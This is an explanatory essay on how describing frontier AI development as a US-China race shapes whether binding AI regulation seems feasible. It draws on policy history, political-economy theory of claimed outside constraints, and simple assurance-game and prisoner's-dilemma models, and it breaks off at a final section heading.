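# How describing AI development as a race affects whether binding regulation seems possible

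## What the race framing claims and what counts as binding regulation

Governments and AI companies often describe the development of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time) as a race, usually between the United States and China. Officials and lobbyists then argue that a country in a race cannot risk rules that slow its own developers. Critics think this reasoning excludes policies that a country could feasibly adopt, and some think it brings about the contest it describes. Others reply that the contest is real whatever anyone calls it. A more cynical view is that talk of a race changes very little, because companies that dislike regulation would have fought it anyway.

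"Race framing" describes AI development as a contest that somebody will win, that no participant can leave and that rules would slow. This is narrower than talk of competition. A minister who wants her country to have a strong AI industry isn't necessarily describing a race.

### The four claims

Speakers usually run the parts of the argument together. There are four, and officials or companies have stated each of them plainly.

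- A rival is trying to get there first. OpenAI (2025), in a letter advising the White House on AI policy, described a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030".
- The winner gains a large and lasting advantage. Three senior officials wrote in the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025): "Whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global AI standards".
- Nobody can leave the contest. The law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, quote Vice President JD Vance's worry that if America paused for safety, we could "find ourselves all enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I."
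- Rules slow whoever adopts them. President Trump put this in an executive order, the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025): "To win, United States AI companies must be free to innovate without cumbersome regulation."

Vance's remark is what political economists call an external constraint claim, a statement that outside forces leave a government or company no choice.

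The case against regulation needs all four claims. If a safety rule delays a developer by three months, that is ordinarily a normal effect of regulation. But if the winner's advantage lasts, the delay can become a permanent loss, and a rival can benefit from it. Both sides could avoid this by slowing down together, but the claim that nobody can leave the race rules that out. Without any one of these claims, the delay is just something to weigh against the rule's benefits.

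The race framing also needs the premise that racing without safeguards makes a country safer on balance, though speakers seldom state it. Even if a country wins by moving fast, winning with unreliable systems must still be worthwhile. Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, coined "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that dismantling safety oversight will deliver security through AI dominance. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), he identifies this premise as one of three assumptions behind that belief. The other two, that a lead lasts and that oversight seriously slows innovation, match claims in the list. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth is unusual in having stated the premise openly. Arbel and Tokson quote him as saying that the "risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment means the fit between an AI system's behaviour and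 human intentions.

### From 2017 to the Action Plan

Accounts of the AI race usually start in July 2017, when China's State Council issued its *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan*. It called AI "a new focus of international competition", spoke of building a "first-mover advantage" and set the goal of making China the world's primary AI innovation centre by 2030. The State Council presented this as a response to the major developed countries, which it wrote were already trying to seize the initiative and were still ahead of China in basic theory, high-end chips and much else. The plan, one of the founding texts of the race, also scheduled a first set of AI laws and regulations for 2025 and a more comprehensive set for 2030, so it treated regulation as part of the programme.

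That same year, Vladimir Putin said that the nation leading in AI would "become the ruler of the world". CNAS, a Washington defence think tank, reported in *Killer Apps* (2019) that this view was commonplace in the world's capitals by April 2019. CNAS thought the "AI arms race" narrative was wrong about where the danger lay and created new dangers.

American technology companies introduced the claim that regulation would make the United States fall behind China. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a history from May 2026, goes back to Mark Zuckerberg's Senate testimony in 2018, after the Cambridge Analytica scandal. He told senators that if they restricted American innovation in areas such as facial recognition, "we're going to fall behind Chinese competitors". In 2021 the National Security Commission on AI, chaired by Eric Schmidt, called for a fivefold rise in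 Pentagon AI spending and tighter export controls on chip-making equipment. The Biden administration imposed sweeping controls on China's access to advanced chips in October 2022. It took the race very seriously, and it also required AI companies to report on safety.

President Trump revoked that reporting order on his first day back in office, in January 2025. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model the same day. David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, said that the Biden order had "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same". The Action Plan followed six months later under the heading "Winning the Race", and it begins, "The United States is in a race to achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence." By December the White House was using the race framing against U.S. state laws.

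Transformer's history comes from people who have taken a position on the subject. Its writer has a forthcoming paper on the race framing with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who has criticised that framing for most of a decade. Transformer also discloses that its main funder has funded some of the think tanks the history covers. The dated quotations are easy to check, but the motives it attributes to companies are harder to verify.

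Ó hÉigeartaigh was already criticizing the race narrative in November 2017, four months after the Chinese plan. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, a paper written that month, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) weighed the risks of the narrative as well as those of an actual race. The dangers they considered included corner-cutting on safety and governance and a higher chance of conflict. If the narrative carries its own risks, race rhetoric can do damage even where no race exists. They saw real changes of strategy behind the rhetoric, in companies competing for scarce researchers and in states announcing ambitions for leadership. They also looked for other ways to describe the rush to build powerful AI, ones that would encourage collaboration.

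Stix and Maas (2021) argue in *Bridging the Gap* that a young policy field is flexible about how it describes its problems, but becomes rigid as public perceptions and interests settle around particular descriptions. They already saw the public framing of AI drifting towards competition and "arms races". They support their worry about lock-in with historical analogies to nanotechnology, recombinant DNA and missile defence, which make it plausible but don't measure it.

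### What counts as binding

Stix and Maas define AI policy broadly, including everything from principles and codes of conduct to legislation. Within that range, binding regulation means legal duties on AI developers that a public authority or court can enforce. If a developer that ignores a rule faces only bad press, the rule is a voluntary pledge.

California's SB 1047, a binding regulation proposed in 2024, would have required companies to test their powerful models for safety before release. In a March 2025 letter, OpenAI proposed instead that companies work with the federal government on a "purely voluntary and optional basis", and that participants receive protection from state rules on frontier model security, giving SB 1047 as an example. The protection would come through preemption, in which a federal law or order overrides state laws on the same matter. OpenAI conceded in a footnote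 that this would take an act of Congress. The voluntary scheme would thus have exempted companies from some binding rules, although people sometimes describe such schemes as a first step towards law.

Some measures are hard to classify. An executive order can bind companies and still be revoked within a day, as the Biden reporting rules were. Trump's order of December 2025 is also a legal instrument, but it places no new safety duties on developers. In it, he directs the Attorney General to challenge state AI laws in court and the Commerce Department to withhold some broadband money from states with "onerous" ones. The White House also uses the order to call for a "minimally burdensome national standard", which could well be binding, so even this administration has not ruled out every legal duty. Its objection to a patchwork of fifty rulebooks is separate from the race argument, since fifty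 rulebooks would be a nuisance even if China had no AI industry.

Export controls are the other case that is hard to classify. They are enforceable law, but they apply mainly to firms that sell chips and chip-making equipment, and their purpose is to slow the rival country. Race framing helped produce them, so whatever its effect on safety rules for domestic developers, it has not made the US government less willing to use law in general.

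### Feasible, as distinct from wanted

Perceived feasibility is how likely people think it is that a policy could be adopted, enforced and tolerated without unacceptable losses, whether or not they want it. The race argument can affect any of these three judgments, in quite different ways.

The race framing can affect whether a rule is adopted. After Senator Bernie Sanders appeared on a Capitol Hill panel with two Chinese scientists to call for cooperation on AI regulation, conservatives accused him of "schmoozing with top Chinese AI governance officials", as Transformer reported. Such an attack makes a rule politically riskier to propose, but makes no argument about the burden the rule would impose. On enforcement, OpenAI objected in its letter that state laws are easier to enforce against American companies than against Chinese ones. It also argued that burdensome compliance could hurt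 American competitiveness and national security. That argument concerns what the country can bear, the question to which the four claims are most directly relevant.

Whether people want a regulation is separate from whether they think it could be adopted. A voter may want mandatory safety tests but assume Congress will never pass them, while a senator may think a bill would pass easily but wreck the industry. A poll that asks only whether people support safety rules can therefore find high support even when many people believe the rules are impossible. Expecting a bill to fail also makes it more likely to fail, because legislators are reluctant to spend time on a bill they think has no chance.

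### Three questions and two rival explanations

Arguments about the AI race tend to slide between three questions:

1. Is there a race?
2. Does the framing narrow the policies that people regard as possible?
3. Does the framing help to create the race?

Whether there is a race depends partly on whether the word refers to how people act or to what they gain by going fast. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, points out that people can be racing, and say so, even when going fast is not clearly in their own interest. She compares them to chess champions playing aggressively in what may not be a tournament. Sam Roggeveen, of the Lowy Institute in Australia, thinks the answer depends on whether AI will be a "super weapon" surpassing nuclear arms, and on whether the United States and China are in an existential struggle or something more like the Cold War.

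Arbel and Tokson write that safety standards, measured pacing and international agreements are all inconceivable "if the only question is who crosses the finish line first". Taken literally, this claim about how the race framing narrows policy is too strong. The Biden administration believed in the race and still imposed reporting duties, and China's State Council planned for competition and for AI laws in the same document. These examples are consistent with a weaker claim, that the framing makes deregulation look necessary when it is one option among several.

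The same paper argues that the framing may also be self-fulfilling, creating the race it describes. Each government invests because it believes the other is racing. The other sees the investment as hostile and responds, and that response is taken as proof of a race. If this is right, evidence of a race in 2026 cannot show that the race would have happened without the framing. Only the order of events could help show that, and the record from 2017 is ambiguous because the State Council was already describing itself as responding to others.

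Even if officials who talk about a race were found to resist binding regulation, that would not show that the framing caused their resistance, because two rival explanations predict the same thing.

One reading is that the constraint is real and officials are only reporting it. Outside observers whom The Hill consulted in July 2025 generally thought the administration was not overstating the race or the importance of winning it. If so, resistance to rules should depend on the state of the competition, easing when the American lead grows or when China regulates its own developers. Governments in the same competitive position should also reach similar conclusions, whatever vocabulary they use. The DeepSeek episode gives this reading little support. R1 prompted fresh calls for deregulation, but Trump revoked the Biden order on the day the model came out, so it can hardly have been the reason.

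The other rival explanation is that interests would have blocked regulation anyway, and the race framing only gives them a justification. If so, speakers' arguments should match their business interests, and there are signs that they do. Nvidia, which sells AI chips, says America wins by "sharing our technologies with the world". Anthropic, which develops AI models, wants tighter export controls so that China does not build powerful AI first. Both appeal to the same race to support opposite policies. In 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his company needed billions to keep pace. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch.

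A motive alone does not prove the interest explanation, though. The outcome would also have to be the same without the race argument. Evidence for this could come from fights where opponents of a rule never mentioned China and won just as often. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which opposed SB 1047, evidently thought the argument was worth paying for, since it funded a website warning that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". But its spending does not show whether the argument changed any legislator's mind.

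The best evidence that the framing itself has an effect would be that people with no stake in the industry judge differently what the law can do when they receive the same facts in different words. Even then, many of those who spread the framing could be acting out of self-interest. Arbel and Tokson allow for a similar mixture among AI companies, where a race puts some under real pressure and gives others a "convenient alibi" for neglecting safety. Abiri puts more weight on self-interest, writing that the Regulation Sacrifice persists because it "serves powerful interests", but still hopes that exposing its errors will lead to better policy. That hope makes sense only if some policymakers believe the argument.

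## How claims of outside constraint limit policy: the theory from political economy

In the 1990s, European politicians who wanted to trim welfare or loosen labour laws often said that globalization left them no choice. Some scholars tried to show that this was false. Others studied how the claim affected politics, whether or not it was true, and developed a theory of how talk of an outside force can reduce the number of policies a government considers. Their field is ideational institutionalism, the study of how ideas, once built into institutions, shape what political actors think they can do. The claim that AI development is a race is of the same kind, so much of the theory applies to it, as do the objections to the theory.

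### Whether a constraint exists and whether anyone believes in it

The central argument comes from Colin Hay and Ben Rosamond's *Globalisation, European Integration and the Discursive Construction of Economic Imperatives* (2002). They argue that once talk of globalization becomes routine in government, it limits what ministers and officials think possible, and it can do so even where the economy imposes no such limit. A finance minister considering a tax rise cannot know how investors will respond, so she acts on what she expects them to do.

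Whether investors would leave is therefore a separate question from whether the minister thinks they would, and investment figures can help answer only the first. If she raises the tax because she wrongly thinks investors will stay, she discovers her mistake when they leave. But if she wrongly thinks they will leave, she doesn't raise the tax and never finds out that they would have stayed, so a false belief in a constraint can last a long time.

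Rosamond (2000), in *Europeanization and Discourses of Globalization*, had already argued that the word "globalization" was powerful because it was vague. A speaker could switch between using it for something that was happening to a country and for something that governments and companies were doing. He was studying the European Commission, and started from the proposition that globalization gave useful arguments to people who wanted more economic governance at the European level. British politicians were citing the same outside force to argue that government should do less. So a belief in outside pressure doesn't by itself favour deregulation, because someone still has to argue for a particular policy as the response.

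Hay and Rosamond sorted talk of globalization by whether speakers presented it as unstoppable or as dependent on political choices, and by whether they thought it good or bad. Berry (2008) recounts their findings in *International Political Economy, the globalisation debate and the analysis of globalisation discourse*. French politicians tended to present globalization as a threat to national culture. Politicians across Western Europe contrasted harmful economic globalization with a gentler "Europeanization". Tony Blair's government in Britain gave different accounts depending on the policy at hand. Hay found one of these, on development policy, in later work with Nicola Smith.

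| Policy area | The Blair government's account of globalization | What the account supported |
|---|---|---|
| Domestic economic policy | Good and unstoppable | Market-friendly policies, including lower corporation tax |
| Trade | Good, but dependent on choices made at the World Trade Organization | Further trade liberalization |
| Aid and development | Good only if governments manage it well | Better management in developing countries |

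The accounts of domestic policy and trade are hard to hold together. If globalization is unstoppable, trade ministers have no need to rescue it.

Hay and Rosamond also suggested that centre-left governments are especially likely to appeal to outside constraints when they reform popular welfare institutions, because their own supporters would otherwise expect them to defend those institutions. Politicians who already dislike the welfare state have less need to justify reform this way.

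### What Labour called necessary

Watson and Hay (2003), in *The Discourse of Globalisation and the Logic of No Alternative*, traced how the British Labour Party came to use the claim of outside constraint. Blair and Gordon Brown, the party's economic spokesman, made the claim in speeches between 1995 and 1997, after Labour had lost four general elections in a row. Brown told business leaders in 1996 that in a global marketplace, traditional national economic policies "no longer have any relevance". On this account, a modern government had to put low inflation first, control public spending tightly, avoid high taxes and keep the labour market flexible.

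Watson and Hay found three different arguments behind claims of outside constraint. The first, from popular business writing, is that the world now has a single market, and investors will instantly punish any government that tries to spend its way to full employment. The second, from political economy, is that voters depend on business investment for their jobs and incomes, so politicians who need votes must keep business happy. The easier it is for business to leave, the more they must concede. Taken to its limit, this implies that the mere prospect of a left-wing government could start an exodus of capital. The third, from macroeconomic theory, is that politicians are tempted to let inflation rise before an election in exchange for lower unemployment. Investors know this and will trust a government only if it limits its own power to do so, for instance by giving an independent central bank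 control of interest rates.

These arguments all lead to the same policies, but they don't fit together well. If states have lost their power to markets, a national strategy for competitiveness makes little sense, yet Labour promised one and intervened heavily in the labour market to pursue it. The party's reasons could also change while the policy stayed the same. Within a week of taking office in May 1997, the new government gave the Bank of England control of interest rates. Beforehand, its leaders had talked mostly about convincing financial markets that they were serious about inflation. Afterwards, they justified the decision as necessary for national competitiveness. Watson and Hay think the second justification sounded better at home, since a party that seemed to serve overseas investors would have been open to attack.

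On their reading, Labour chose these supposedly necessary policies for electoral reasons. It had decided to win over middle-class voters in marginal seats who distrusted it as a party of "tax and spend". These voters had little reason to trust a promise not to raise taxes, so it was more reassuring for Labour to say that it *couldn't* raise them. The claim also helped with Labour's traditional supporters, who might have seen the change as a betrayal, because Blair could present it as adaptation to a new world.

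Watson and Hay are less convincing when they argue that the constraint was weak. They point out that the split of Britain's exports between European Union and other markets had shifted from 40:60 to 60:40 since 1960, which they read as the reverse of globalization. But export shares measure where goods go, and Labour's claim was mainly about how fast investors can move money.

Their account of what caused Labour's "inevitable" policies also contains a tension. They attribute the policies to a particular way of talking about globalization, not to a change in the world economy. But they also write that Labour had already committed itself to those policies and adopted the talk to serve its electoral strategy. If so, the talk can't have caused the original decision. That fits the rival explanation based on interests.

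The two positions are easier to reconcile if talk of globalization had its effect later. Watson and Hay describe how this could happen. Calling a policy necessary takes it out of political argument, so fewer people contest it. Institutions built on the claim are then hard to undo. The Bank of England, for example, still sets interest rates under governments whose leaders never gave those speeches. This account is plausible, but a study of speeches cannot show how Labour would have governed if its leaders had never mentioned globalization.

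### How the claim comes to look true

The theory describes a sequence of five steps. Corporate tax makes a good example, because the sums are simple. The figures here are invented.

1. **Claim.** Business groups and economists warn that capital will leave the country unless the government cuts its corporate tax rate from 30% to 25%.
2. **Belief.** Ministers and officials come to accept this.
3. **Options dropped.** The finance ministry stops preparing estimates for a rate of 30%. Parties stop proposing it.
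4. **Conduct that fits the claim.** The government cuts the rate to 25%.
5. **Apparent confirmation.** Capital stays. Officials conclude that the cut kept it there.

Suppose companies declare £100 billion in taxable profit. If all the profit stays in the country, the old rate of 30% raises £30 billion and the new rate of 25% raises £25 billion. For the cut to pay for itself, at least a sixth of the profit would have had to leave at the old rate. If only a twentieth would have left, the old rate would still have raised £28.5 billion, and the cut costs the treasury £3.5 billion a year. Revenue isn't the only consideration, since departing companies may also take jobs with them. But the government never learns how much profit would have left, because it didn't keep the rate at 30%.

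So far the claim only looks true. Now suppose the neighbouring country sees the cut, fears losing companies and lowers its own rate to 24%. The warning that started the process is now more accurate, because companies have a real reason to move that they didn't have before. If both countries began at 30% with £100 billion of profit each, and both end near 25% with profits unchanged, together they have given up about £10 billion a year in tax revenue, and neither has gained any companies.

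The sociologist Robert K. Merton named this pattern in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948). In his best-known example, depositors hear a rumour that a sound bank is insolvent and rush to withdraw their money, which makes it insolvent. Merton defined a self-fulfilling prophecy as a false belief that leads to behaviour that makes it true. The tax cut meets that definition only once the neighbour responds, and until then the ministers have merely misread the evidence.

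Better evidence can correct a misreading, but it may do little about a constraint that people have since made real. In the bank example, a depositor who knows that the rumour was false still has good reason to withdraw her money if she expects everyone else to withdraw theirs. Hay (2016), in *Good in a crisis*, is therefore too optimistic when he writes that people shatter a self-fulfilling prophecy as soon as they realise that it might be one. Merton's own solution was institutional, and he noted that American bank failures fell sharply after the government introduced deposit insurance, which removed the reason to run. The equivalent for tax is an agreement between countries, and for AI it would be some way for rivals to reassure each other, a problem that game theorists have modelled.

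Companies can go through the same sequence. Berry retells a case from the political economists Angus Cameron and Ronen Palan. In 2001, Michael Bonsignore, the head of the technology conglomerate Honeywell, tried to merge his firm with General Electric to prepare for a global market that he thought was inevitable. Observers then count such mergers as proof that the global market has arrived. But the European Union blocked this one, which suggests that the market was less borderless than he supposed.

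A claim can also rule out a policy option without much persuasion, because it is enough for people to believe that everyone else believes it. Watson and Hay quote the economist Paul Krugman on how "everybody important" comes to share an economic story, until agreeing with it is almost a test of whether a person deserves a hearing. An official in that setting may privately doubt the story and still leave an option out of a briefing paper, because including it would make her look unserious.

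### Interests need interpreting

Mark Blyth's *Great Transformations* (2002) is the standard reply to the objection that all of this is irrelevant because businesses know what they want and usually get it. Blyth compared the United States and Sweden in the 1930s and the 1970s, when economic crisis broke up the existing order. He argued that in such conditions businesses and unions cannot work out their interests from their circumstances alone. They need some theory of what has gone wrong before they can tell which policies would help them or who their allies are.

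Hay goes further and treats interests as always open to interpretation. In his example, people who see the 2008 financial crisis as a crisis of public debt will think cutting the deficit is the obvious answer, while those who see it as a crisis of growth will think it perverse. A company's view of its interests depends on which account it accepts.

Blyth's argument bears on the claim that interests would have blocked AI regulation anyway. An AI developer might see mandatory safety testing as an unacceptable delay, as protection against a disaster that would turn the public against the whole industry, or as a burden that would be harder for its smaller competitors to bear. Its finances don't determine which view is right, and a manager who thinks in terms of a race will probably see testing as a delay. The argument is much weaker where a company's interest is obvious, as it is when the company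 faces a large fine.

### Sincere belief and strategic use

In a footnote that Berry considers crucial, Hay and Rosamond point out that people can choose whether to mention a constraint but not whether to believe in it. A minister may keep quiet about a constraint she believes in, or invoke one she doesn't. Public speeches alone rarely show what she believes. But Hay and Rosamond argued that when the same politicians call globalization unstoppable in one speech and fragile in another, there are clear grounds for suspecting that they are speaking strategically.

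Berry disagrees, with good reason. The inconsistent statements came from different policy areas, and political ideas are flexible enough that a sincere person can stress different sides of them in different settings. A better test would compare what politicians tell different audiences about the same issue.

The political scientist Vivien Schmidt draws a distinction that can help test whether officials believe a constraint is real. In "coordinative" discourse, policymakers work out a policy among themselves, and in "communicative" discourse, political leaders explain and justify it to the public. Officials who plan around a constraint in their private deliberations probably believe in it, but one that appears only in public speeches is probably there to sell the policy.

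Some evidence of this kind exists for globalization. *How Policy-Makers (Really) Understand Globalization* (2010) reports a survey of politicians and civil servants in Britain and Ireland. The politicians' private views were noticeably less fatalistic than their public statements, which supports the strategic reading. But the survey found that even sceptical respondents defined their views in relation to the same free-market assumptions. An earlier analysis, *Mapping the political discourse of globalisation and European integration* (2008), found that misconceptions about globalization persisted among British and Irish elites despite contrary evidence. It also found that their commitment to the prevailing view seemed rather fragile once they considered who gained and who lost.

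Politicians most likely exaggerated a constraint that they partly believed in. But some may have overstated their freedom in the surveys, because few politicians like to think of themselves as powerless.

Whether politicians sincerely believe a claim of outside constraint or use it strategically affects what might change a policy. Good evidence that capital would stay could persuade a minister who honestly fears that it would leave, but a minister who only uses the argument will find another one. Strategic claims can also become sincere beliefs over time. A party leader may adopt a line for one election, and ten years later the officials who grew up with it may treat it as common knowledge.

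### Three objections

In 2011, the political scientist Stephen Bell questioned the need for Hay's "constructivist institutionalism", which treats institutions and interests as products of shared ideas. Bell accepted that ideas matter but argued that constructivists paid too little attention to real institutions and material circumstances. He thought an older approach, historical institutionalism, could account for ideas and for politicians' independent judgment while still treating the constraints around them as real.

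In his 2016 article, Hay defends the constructivist position with the example of a ten-euro note. The note's value depends on people treating it as money, but its owner cannot turn it into a twenty by wishing. Institutions are real in the same way. Nobody can wish them away alone, but people made them and could collectively make them differently. Hay also grants that facts limit which accounts of a situation are credible, which puts him closer to Bell than the tone of the debate suggests. The remaining question is how tightly the facts limit those accounts in a given case.

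Hay's answer doesn't help a government decide which constraints it could overcome. Bond markets depend on shared expectations, but they can still bring down a prime minister. In September 2022, Liz Truss's government in Britain announced large unfunded tax cuts, including the cancellation of a planned rise in corporation tax. Investors sold government bonds, and the sell-off ended her premiership within weeks. Politicians usually describe markets as forcing governments to keep corporation tax low, but in this case market pressure led to a higher rate. Her government restored the planned rise, and the main rate went from 19% to 25% in April 2023.

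Tax competition is also partly real. Michael Devereux, Ben Lockwood and Michela Redoano, in *Do Countries Compete over Corporate Tax Rates?* (2008), studied 21 rich countries in the 1980s and 1990s and found that governments did respond to each other's rates. This alone would not distinguish real pressure from shared belief, since governments that merely feared losing capital would also copy each other's cuts. But the responses appeared among countries that had lifted their controls on moving capital abroad, where real pressure should be strongest, which suggests that governments were reacting to more than a shared belief.

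Even so, a real constraint can be much weaker than people claim. Politicians in the 1990s talked as if capital were almost perfectly mobile, but Rosamond describes work by the political scientist Geoffrey Garrett, who found that countries with strong unions and social democratic institutions could do well in an open world economy. Governments can also weaken a constraint by agreement. In 2021 more than 130 governments backed a minimum corporate tax rate of 15% for large multinationals, although President Trump disowned the deal in January 2025. Anyone who claims that a constraint limits policy should be able to say how strong it is and what would loosen it.

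The third objection comes from climate policy, where politicians have long argued that their country shouldn't act while others hold back. Michaël Aklin and Matto Mildenberger, in *Prisoners of the Wrong Dilemma* (2020), argued that fear of free-riding explains much less than scholars had assumed. If governments feared that others would benefit from their sacrifices, they should make their own efforts conditional on what others do. There is little evidence that they do this. When the United States abandoned the Kyoto Protocol in 2001, for example, most other members went ahead. Aklin and Mildenberger think the real obstacle is a domestic conflict over who pays, so the progress of climate policy depends on how strong its supporters are compared with fossil fuel producers and heavy industry.

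Evidence that governments do not respond to each other's behaviour does not rule out free-riding. In a pure prisoner's dilemma, each government does better by not contributing, whatever the others do, so it would ignore their behaviour. Governments that take on real costs without waiting for the others are harder to explain as free-riders.

Applied to AI, the argument casts doubt on both explanations that involve a race. It suggests that politicians who say "we can't regulate because China won't" may be no more constrained by China than climate laggards were by other polluters. It also strengthens the case that company interests, rather than talk of a race, block regulation. However, framing could still matter in a domestic conflict. AI developers are few, and they need allies who have no stake in their profits. Most voters and legislators would not oppose a safety rule to save a company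 money, but they might oppose it to keep their country safe from a rival. If the race argument persuades them, it affects who wins the conflict.

### What the theory predicts for AI law

Hay doubts that anyone can deduce institutional change in advance and recommends tracing it case by case. Researchers can still check the consequences of the five steps.

The theory's most distinctive prediction is that if the race framing limits what people think possible, binding duties on AI developers should drop out of discussion before anyone has estimated how much delay they would cause. Drafting notes, impact assessments and committee records would show this better than final votes. It would count against the theory if these records showed that officials compared particular duties, estimated the delay from each and rejected them on those estimates. It would also count against the theory if officials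 never took the race argument seriously and dropped the duties because a donor objected.

If competition really limits which rules are feasible, it should also make some rules harder to accept than others. Reporting a serious accident takes a developer very little time, while obtaining a licence before training a model could take months. Someone responding to actual competitive pressure would tolerate the reporting duty far more readily than the licence, but someone who thinks only about winning or losing a race may reject both in the same words. If opposition increases with the delay a rule would cause, the race framing is probably doing little more than describing the situation.

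Hay and Rosamond's point about centre-left governments suggests that the race argument should matter most to politicians who would otherwise be inclined to regulate, or whose voters want them to. A legislator who opposes most business regulation would vote against an AI bill regardless of competition with China. A legislator who has supported privacy and consumer protection laws but rejects an AI safety bill because of the race is a more informative case. The fights over US AI laws offer several chances to test this.

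If officials and executives describe AI development as a race mainly for strategic reasons, their public and private statements are likely to differ. Letters to the White House and speeches to Congress are communicative discourse in Schmidt's sense. Internal emails and planning documents, which court cases and leaks sometimes make public, would be better evidence of what officials and executives believe.

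Claims of outside constraint are likely to seem more strongly confirmed in AI than in tax. A finance ministry at least has published tax rates and revenue figures, but there is no agreed measure of how much of its lead, in months, a country loses by adopting a safety rule. Believers in the race can say that deregulation worked if the United States stays ahead without binding rules, and that it didn't go far enough if China catches up. Someone who would support deregulation after either result isn't learning from the evidence, and it would be fair to ask them to name in advance a result that would change their mind.

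Lock-in depends on the claim's legal form. An executive order against state AI laws could be undone as quickly as the Biden reporting rules were. A federal statute that preempts state laws would be closer to what Labour did with the Bank of England, since it would keep limiting the states after the politicians who passed it had left office, even if nobody still believed there was a race.

The theory would be seriously weakened if legislators who fully accept the race framing passed binding duties as readily as those who reject it. An agreement between the United States and China on verifiable limits would also test the theory. If resistance to domestic rules then faded, the constraint had been real, or at least people had sincerely believed in it. If the same opponents kept resisting with a new argument, Aklin and Mildenberger's account of a conflict over who bears the burden would fit better.

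## When belief in a race can create one: formal models

A finance minister who fears that capital will leave is guessing about investors, but a government deciding whether to regulate AI is guessing about another government that is also guessing about it. Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, suits this problem. Even a simple game can show when believing in a race would produce one and when the belief makes no difference.

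### Two states and a guess

Suppose two states each decide whether to regulate their AI developers or race. The table shows what one state gets from each combination, in invented units. The other state faces the same choices and payoffs.

| | The other state regulates | The other state races |
|---|---|---|
| **Regulate** | 4 | 0 |
| **Race** | 3 | 2 |

Let p be the government's estimate of the chance that the other state will regulate. On average, regulating is then worth 4p, and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. Regulating is better when 4p > 2 + p, or when p is above 2/3.

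A government that puts p at 0.7 will regulate, since regulating is worth 2.8 and racing 2.7. Suppose its officials then spend a year hearing that the rival will never accept limits, and their estimate falls to 0.6. Regulating is now worth 2.4 and racing 2.6, so the government races, although nothing about the rival has changed. When the rival notices, it has good reason to race too. Both states end up with 2 when they could have had 4. The people who warned of a race then seem to have been right, as in Merton's bank run.

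This is an assurance game, in which each state prefers restraint if it is confident enough that the other will show restraint too. The game has two stable outcomes, or Nash equilibria, in which neither state gains by switching alone. In one both states regulate, and in the other both race.

If the lone racer's payoff rises from 3 to 5, racing is worth 2 + 3p, which is more than 4p for any p. The game is then a prisoner's dilemma, and talk that lowers p from 0.7 to 0.6 has no effect, because the government would have raced anyway.

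The claim that AI development is a race can be self-fulfilling in an assurance game but not in a prisoner's dilemma. People who call the race unavoidable are claiming that it is a prisoner's dilemma, usually without saying so. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes this point about a commentator who wrote, "Winner takes all, and there is no pause button."

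Some such statements are still true in an assurance game. Once both states are racing, a state that stops alone cuts its payoff from 2 to 0, so a minister who says "we can't stop while they continue" is right in either game. But in an assurance game, believable evidence that the other side will stop is enough to let both states stop, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma something has to change the payoffs, such as a penalty for racing.

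Race talk can also change the payoffs that people think they face. If officials come to believe that the winner will dominate the world, they may mistake a payoff of 3 for a payoff of 5. They will then race however much they trust the rival, and they won't find out what restraint would have brought. Framing can therefore matter a great deal by persuading governments that they are in a prisoner's dilemma when they aren't. If they really are in one, framing makes no difference.

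The example also leaves out the domestic benefits of regulation, such as preventing accidents. Suppose a state gains an extra benefit b whenever it regulates. In the assurance game, regulating is then better when 4p + b is greater than 2 + p, so the threshold falls from 2/3 to (2 − b)/3. If b is 0.5, the threshold is 1/2, and a drop in p from 0.7 to 0.6 no longer changes the decision. If b is above 2, the state should regulate even if it is certain that its rival will race.

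A large enough domestic benefit, b, also changes the prisoner's dilemma. Regulating is better in that game when p is above 2 − b, so a benefit of 1.5 turns it into an assurance game with a threshold of 1/2. Abiri argues that deregulation makes a country less safe whatever its rivals do, which amounts to saying that b is large. Someone could accept all of the hawks' claims about China and still disagree with them about how much regulation benefits a country domestically.

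### Which game is AI?

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) try to argue from one game to the other, starting with the prisoner's dilemma that they think supporters of racing have in mind. The race is for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI at least as proficient as the most competent humans in every cognitive domain. In the initial game, a lone racer gets 4, mutual restraint gives each state 3, a mutual race gives each 2, and a state left behind gets 0. They then lower the payoff for a mutual race to 1, because they think it would raise the risks of war and of losing control of AI. They also lower the lone racer's payoff to 3, because a small lead may not be enough to dominate everyone else. They conclude that racing is no longer always the better choice.

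On those numbers, though, racing is never worse than restraint. Against a rival that holds back, both give 3, and against a rival that races, racing gives 1 and restraint 0, so a cautious government would still race. Restraint would be the better choice against a restrained rival if, for example, winning alone were worth only 2.5 because hasty development endangers the winner too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum do think that racing is dangerous for the likely winner, and they ask readers to take only the order of the payoffs seriously, but that order includes the tie at 3.

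Their stronger argument, about p, is that a government that races gives its opponent a reason to race. A government that races because it assumes its opponent will may therefore make that assumption come true. They take no position on what a government should do if it were certain that its opponent would race regardless, a case they consider unrealistic.

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue from the hawks' own premises that the race is an assurance game, which they call a trust dilemma. If superintelligence (AI far beyond human abilities) would bring a decisive military advantage, then a race to build it risks both a war between great powers and a loss of control. If states care most about survival, they should want to avoid both. Researchers at RAND, an American policy research organisation, have studied both kinds of game. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2026), in *A Prisoner's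 Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, account for states' beliefs about costs and when AGI will arrive. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, finds that adding shared risks that build up over time could create conditions for cooperation.

### Racing to the precipice

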